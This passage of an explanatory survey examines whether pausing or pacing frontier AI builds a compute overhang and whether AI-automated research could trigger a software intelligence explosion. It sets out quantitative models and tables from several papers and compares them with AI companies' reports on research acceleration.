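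*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 essay, makes a similar case. A pause would reduce spending on chip design, factories, research and supporting software, and fewer people would enter the field. Developers might catch up quickly if only one input slowed, but they would have to rebuild several, and some of that work has to happen in sequence.

The essay also questions how much harm a fast catch-up would do. Suppose the last stretch before superintelligence, when models are most useful for safety research, would take two years without a pause. If developers needed 18 months to use up the overhang after a pause, safety researchers would lose six months of that stretch, but they would have had the whole pause to work with the older models.

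One commenter calculated that a three-year pause would allow a training run 32,000 times larger, by multiplying a 64-fold gain in hardware, a 64-fold gain in algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending. The hardware figure assumes three new generations of graphics cards in three years, each four times as good as the last, but Nvidia took two years to move from the 3090 to the 4090.

The table compares this with slower rates, where calculation per dollar doubles every two years and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Without a pause, training compute would grow fivefold a year. Combined with the algorithmic gains, effective compute would grow 3,375-fold in three years. The last column gives the share of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, that a developer could recover in its first training run after the pause.

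| Assumption for a three-year pause | Hardware per dollar | Algorithms | Spending | Total | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter's figures | 64 | 64 | 8 | 32,768 | over 100% |
| Slower rates, budget doubles yearly | 2.8 | 27 | 8 | 611 | 79% |
| Slower rates, same budget | 2.8 | 27 | 1 | 76 | 53% |
| Same budget, algorithms advance at half speed | 2.8 | 5.2 | 1 | 15 | 33% |

Even the jump in the last row would be large for a single training run. But none of the slower cases returns AI to where it would have been without the pause. The result depends heavily on whether research and spending continue.

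In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman describes two extremes for what could happen after a pause. Progress could return to where it would have been without the pause, or it could resume at its old rate from where it stopped. He expects something in between. One way to judge is to imagine a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 used. If better algorithms tripled training efficiency each year, efficiency rose 243-fold in the five years between 2018 and GPT-4's release, so the 2018 model would have fallen far short of GPT-4.

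Stein-Perlman adds that developers learn from each training run, so a very large run goes better after a somewhat smaller one. A pause would also reduce the revenue, talent and useful data that AI progress brings in. An overhang matters only if developers can suddenly use it, because a government repeals the limit on training compute, a court strikes it down or companies find a way around it. He therefore suggests a limit that rises gradually.

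### Busy machines during a pause

A pause might stop only the largest training runs. Commenters on the 2023 essay considered this the most realistic kind of pause and expected most of the overhang to build up anyway. Researchers could still improve algorithms on small models, and people would still buy chips to run existing models.

This second point is stronger now than it was in 2023, because some leading developers use a third to a half of their compute to serve customers. If training stopped, developers could use the freed machines, and any new ones, to serve more customers. All the machines would be in use, but developers could move many of them to research when the pause ended, though they would lose revenue.

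Customers might not want that much more service, though. In 2025 they spent much of what they saved from cheaper tokens on better models, and a pause would stop the release of better models. If demand for the existing ones levelled off, companies would order fewer chips and less compute would build up. But if customers kept finding new uses for the old models, their payments would fund the hardware for a later jump in capability.

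Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of how a developer might reallocate its compute. The share used for AI capabilities research drops from 64 to 19 percent, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Most of the rest goes to safety work, and 7 percent is idle both before and after the change.

If the limit ended suddenly, the developer could increase its research compute 3.4-fold by returning to the old shares. If its total compute grew 3.3-fold a year under the limit, as the world's stock of AI chips has, research would regain its original amount of compute after about a year. Lifting the limit then would raise research compute to 3.4 times that amount. Larsen and Dean estimate that a slightly stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

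The size of the reserve also depends on whether compute for safety work comes from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take it from either. Taking compute from customers doesn't delay new capabilities, so the developer has nothing to catch up on. Taking it from research does delay them, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but developers could later move the compute back.

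### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The think tank IFP takes pacing to mean moving computing power and staff away from the riskiest research and towards applications, customers and safety. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) contrasts this with a pause, which he thinks would mean resuming from a worse position.

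In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September), Dario Amodei called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November), he again rejected a pause but proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Olle Häggström, a critic of the company, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

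Whether a delay builds an overhang depends on what it blocks. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), the forum writer annawang proposes a rule that would delay a model's internal deployment but let developers keep training it while they test it. Annawang warns that blocking training as well "results in an algorithmic overhang", because researchers would keep finding better methods that they couldn't yet apply.

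At recent rates of progress, such short delays can't leave much to catch up on. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from training compute and threefold from algorithms), a complete halt would put it behind by at most a factor of 1.4 after six weeks and 2.0 after 90 days. These factors would be larger if AI were already speeding up research.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a computer model of AI progress to compare delaying training with delaying the use of new AI models for research. In the model, postponing training by six weeks pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The developer thus makes up more than 90 percent of the lost time, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new AI model for research would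 delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result from the same group's model. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the last approved AI model, which is only slightly behind. No growing reserve builds up, because each wait ends with one AI model's worth of improvement and then starts again for the next. All these figures depend on the assumptions in the group's model, since no developer has yet completed such a programme.

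Longer agreements raise the original worry again. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, considers requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers. This would stop companies from training new frontier models, but they could prepare training data in advance, and engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. The group warns that an international agreement could keep a lot of compute out of capability research, and that this compute would be "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It has therefore proposed that countries be able to destroy one another's AI compute if that happens.

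A country that slows down alone may see the same reserve as a safeguard. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's main advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. A temporary slowdown would leave most of that hardware in place, so American companies could speed up again if China got too close.

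## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

Amodei's proposed waiting period targets AI models that help build their successors. Such models can turn an efficiency gain into more research. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to run each copy of a model, the same machines can run twice as many copies, and they may find the next improvement sooner. Forecasters call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating on its own, without more chips or human researchers.

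How much AI research speeds itself up depends heavily on where efficiency gains go. A gain that a developer uses to serve customers, or that research agents use up on repeated checks, doesn't help find the next one.

### When each gain pays for the next

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts from the point where AI can do every task in AI software research. In its simplest model, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. Once the AI researchers have written enough papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run twice as many of them. The AI researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. The table shows two versions of this model.

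| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, slowing case | Months | Papers needed, explosive case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the explosive case, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to eight months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite. Physical limits would stop real progress well short of that. Doublings get faster only if each one needs fewer than twice as many papers as the one before, so that the gain in research speed outweighs the extra work.

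For real research, Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. Each software doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. That is 35 percent longer at r = 0.7 and 37 percent shorter at r = 3. Progress can be fast even when it is slowing. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

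Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing past efficiency gains with the growth in research effort. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for SAT solvers. They then allow for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training stage, each of which might double r, and settle on a range of about 1 to 4. The case for r being well above 1 therefore depends heavily on adjustments that nobody has measured. Some of the estimates, including the one for image recognition, are based on the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI systems that can do research at once depends on the computing power needed to run each one.

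### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli models two kinds of software improvement, because a single measure can't separate them. Efficiency is research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI already does, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If a model starts writing better code with the same compute, that counts as efficiency, because it could already write code.

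Research in this model needs many different tasks, and extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. Let L be the number of human researchers and X the amount of machine labour, measured in equivalent researchers. X equals efficiency multiplied by the compute that runs AI researchers. If α is the share of tasks AI can do, the most research the two can produce together is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

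where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well one task can substitute for another. Once α exceeds X / (L + X), people have time to help with the automated tasks too, and R is simply L + X.

The table shows research output as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone, calculated using this formula and Tadepalli's central value of σ, 0.61.

| Machine labour, as a multiple of human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
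|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited machine labour raises output less than sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. Efficiency gains alone can therefore raise output only so far. Greater capability is also limited without efficiency gains. In the top row, raising the automated share from 50 to 90 percent adds nothing, because the same compute has to cover more tasks.

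To find out whether progress accelerates, Tadepalli adds an equation for the technology level A:

rate of change of A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β).

Here δ sets the overall speed, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). With chips and staff fixed, an explosion requires both

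- efficiency returns: λη / β > 1
- capability returns: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, much like r in the earlier model. The capability returns are the equivalent number for the ceiling that human-only tasks put on research (the bottom row of the table). In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up. AI never takes over every task in this model, but an explosion is still possible if the share left to humans shrinks fast enough.

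### What recent data imply

Researchers can't observe η, μ or β directly, but if research and technology grow at steady rates, the returns equal ratios of growth rates that they can estimate. Tadepalli uses continuous yearly rates and puts efficiency growth at 0.92, which means efficiency grows by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year. Staff at leading AI companies have grown at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

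The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The last column shows the efficiency returns that each would give by itself.

| Evidence | Gain per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed GPQA-Diamond score, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image-recognition model to a fixed accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
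| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The price estimate gets the most weight because it measures the cost of running a model, but it depends heavily on which open-weight models are included. The last estimate leaves out gains that grow with training compute, such as those from the transformer. If most future gains are of that kind, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would gain much less than 2.5-fold a year.

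Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs.

A longer horizon has to be converted into a share of research work. Tadepalli assumes that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−1.31), so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. The capability returns are then

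(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45,

where 1.93 is the growth rate of the horizon and 0.39 is 1 − σ. The exponent comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took people 18.5 hours, so the data reveal little about projects that take weeks.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
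|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence, which is noisy and describes past AI development. A more robust finding is that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the bottleneck. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of simulations and was the only obstacle to an explosion in 37 percent, compared with 7 percent for capability.

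Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for learning the other five inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

### Overhead inside AI research

Efficiency returns are proportional to efficiency growth, so growing overhead lowers them. Suppose, in an example that is not Tadepalli's, that research agents run more checks and reread more text each year, and that this takes up a quarter of the growth. Useful efficiency then grows at a rate of 0.69 instead of 0.92, and the returns drop to 0.69 / 0.86 = 0.80, below the threshold. Losing about 7 percent of the growth would bring returns down to the threshold. Tadepalli considers a legal cap on efficiency progress as a way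 to prevent an explosion, and puts the necessary cut at about 6 percent.

Overhead slows the growth of research output only if it takes a larger share of compute each year. If agents waste half their compute every year, they produce half as much research as they could, but their output grows just as fast. To reduce growth by a quarter, overhead has to shrink the useful share of research compute by about a fifth every year.

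Removing research overhead has the opposite effect, but only once. If engineers doubled the useful share from 50 to 100 percent in a year, useful efficiency would grow 5-fold that year instead of 2.5-fold. Growth would then return to its old rate, because no waste would be left to remove.

The uncertainty in the data is much larger than the effect of overhead in this example. Reducing both ends of the 95 percent interval by a quarter changes it from 0.45–2.52 to 0.34–1.89, which still includes 1. The price data already reflect some overhead, since they include every token a model uses to reach a test score. Only overhead that grows faster in research than on these tests should lower the estimate further.

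Extra steps can also raise capability, since an agent that checks its work may finish longer tasks, which would raise its time horizon. That could still make an explosion less likely in Tadepalli's model, because it would use up efficiency to improve capability, and efficiency has much less margin.

### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need to test their ideas, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A rough adjustment treats experiment compute as another research input. Total inputs then grow at a rate of 1.15 instead of 0.86, and the efficiency returns fall to 0.80 with no overhead.

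How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, that suggests the two can substitute for each other.

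The first version of Whitfill and Wu's model compares researchers with total research compute and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. When the elasticity is above 1, a fixed supply of compute need not stop an intelligence explosion. The second version replaces total compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of the largest models, which take more compute as the models grow. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In that case, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that even a fixed human staff could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

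The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, so the second estimate is especially doubtful. It also puts research at a quarter of research and training compute combined, whereas *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate of 90 percent for OpenAI in 2024. The error would matter little if the true ratio stayed the same over the years, but a changing ratio could distort both estimates.

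Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of compute. They could choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop the run once the result is clear. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But small experiments can mislead, as they did with the 2020 rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. Training a new model can also take months, which would delay each round of improvement unless efficiency gains shortened the runs too.

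### Comparing the models with reported productivity

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines more directly how much more productive researchers become when they get a better model. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In its calibration, doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, and each 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability, defined as the exponential of the index, by 6.5 percent. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if one extra point on the index makes research at least 1 / 6.5 ≈ 15 percent more productive.

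Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Even if the whole increase came after February 2025, productivity rose only 9 percent per point. At the threshold rate, 16 points would have made staff almost 12 times as productive. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return was probably lower. The paper also suggests that the return has been rising, and doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

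Its result suggests an explosion is less likely than Tadepalli's central estimate does, but the two are compatible because they concern different periods. Tadepalli asks whether past rates of progress would be fast enough once AI labour dominates research, while the 9 percent figure describes a period when people still did much of the work.

Progress could speed up temporarily even if the feedback loop can't sustain itself. AI may speed up one part of development until another part becomes the bottleneck. Some kinds of work also have limited room for improvement, such as tuning the serving code that OpenAI's Sol rewrote. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

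### What AI companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed published account of how the company's researchers use AI. It reports that until June, agents in the research organisation ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. The median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

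These figures measure how much compute the agents use, not how much research they produce. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

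The same document contains good evidence that research compute can be redirected. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, and about 85 percent of the freed compute went to other models. The compute moved within days, although it moved between research projects rather than from customers to research.

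*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This figure is hard to interpret because more code isn't necessarily better, and writing code is only part of research. A more relevant test compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

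Google DeepMind has given two accounts that seem to conflict. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

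Both accounts could be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort each year to keep progress steady. AI could be a major factor by supplying much of that extra effort, without making progress any faster. Kavukcuoglu also used the term broadly, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which doesn't imply self-sustaining acceleration.

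Public results look more like the October account. *Q* (2026), an August note on how far AI has accelerated discovery, found no appreciable acceleration in the overall public record of algorithmic optimisation. It calls this a puzzle because simple AI systems had already beaten the best known solutions to several optimisation problems at trivial cost. One possible explanation is that companies keep their best efficiency gains secret, in which case the public record would understate any speed-up inside those companies.
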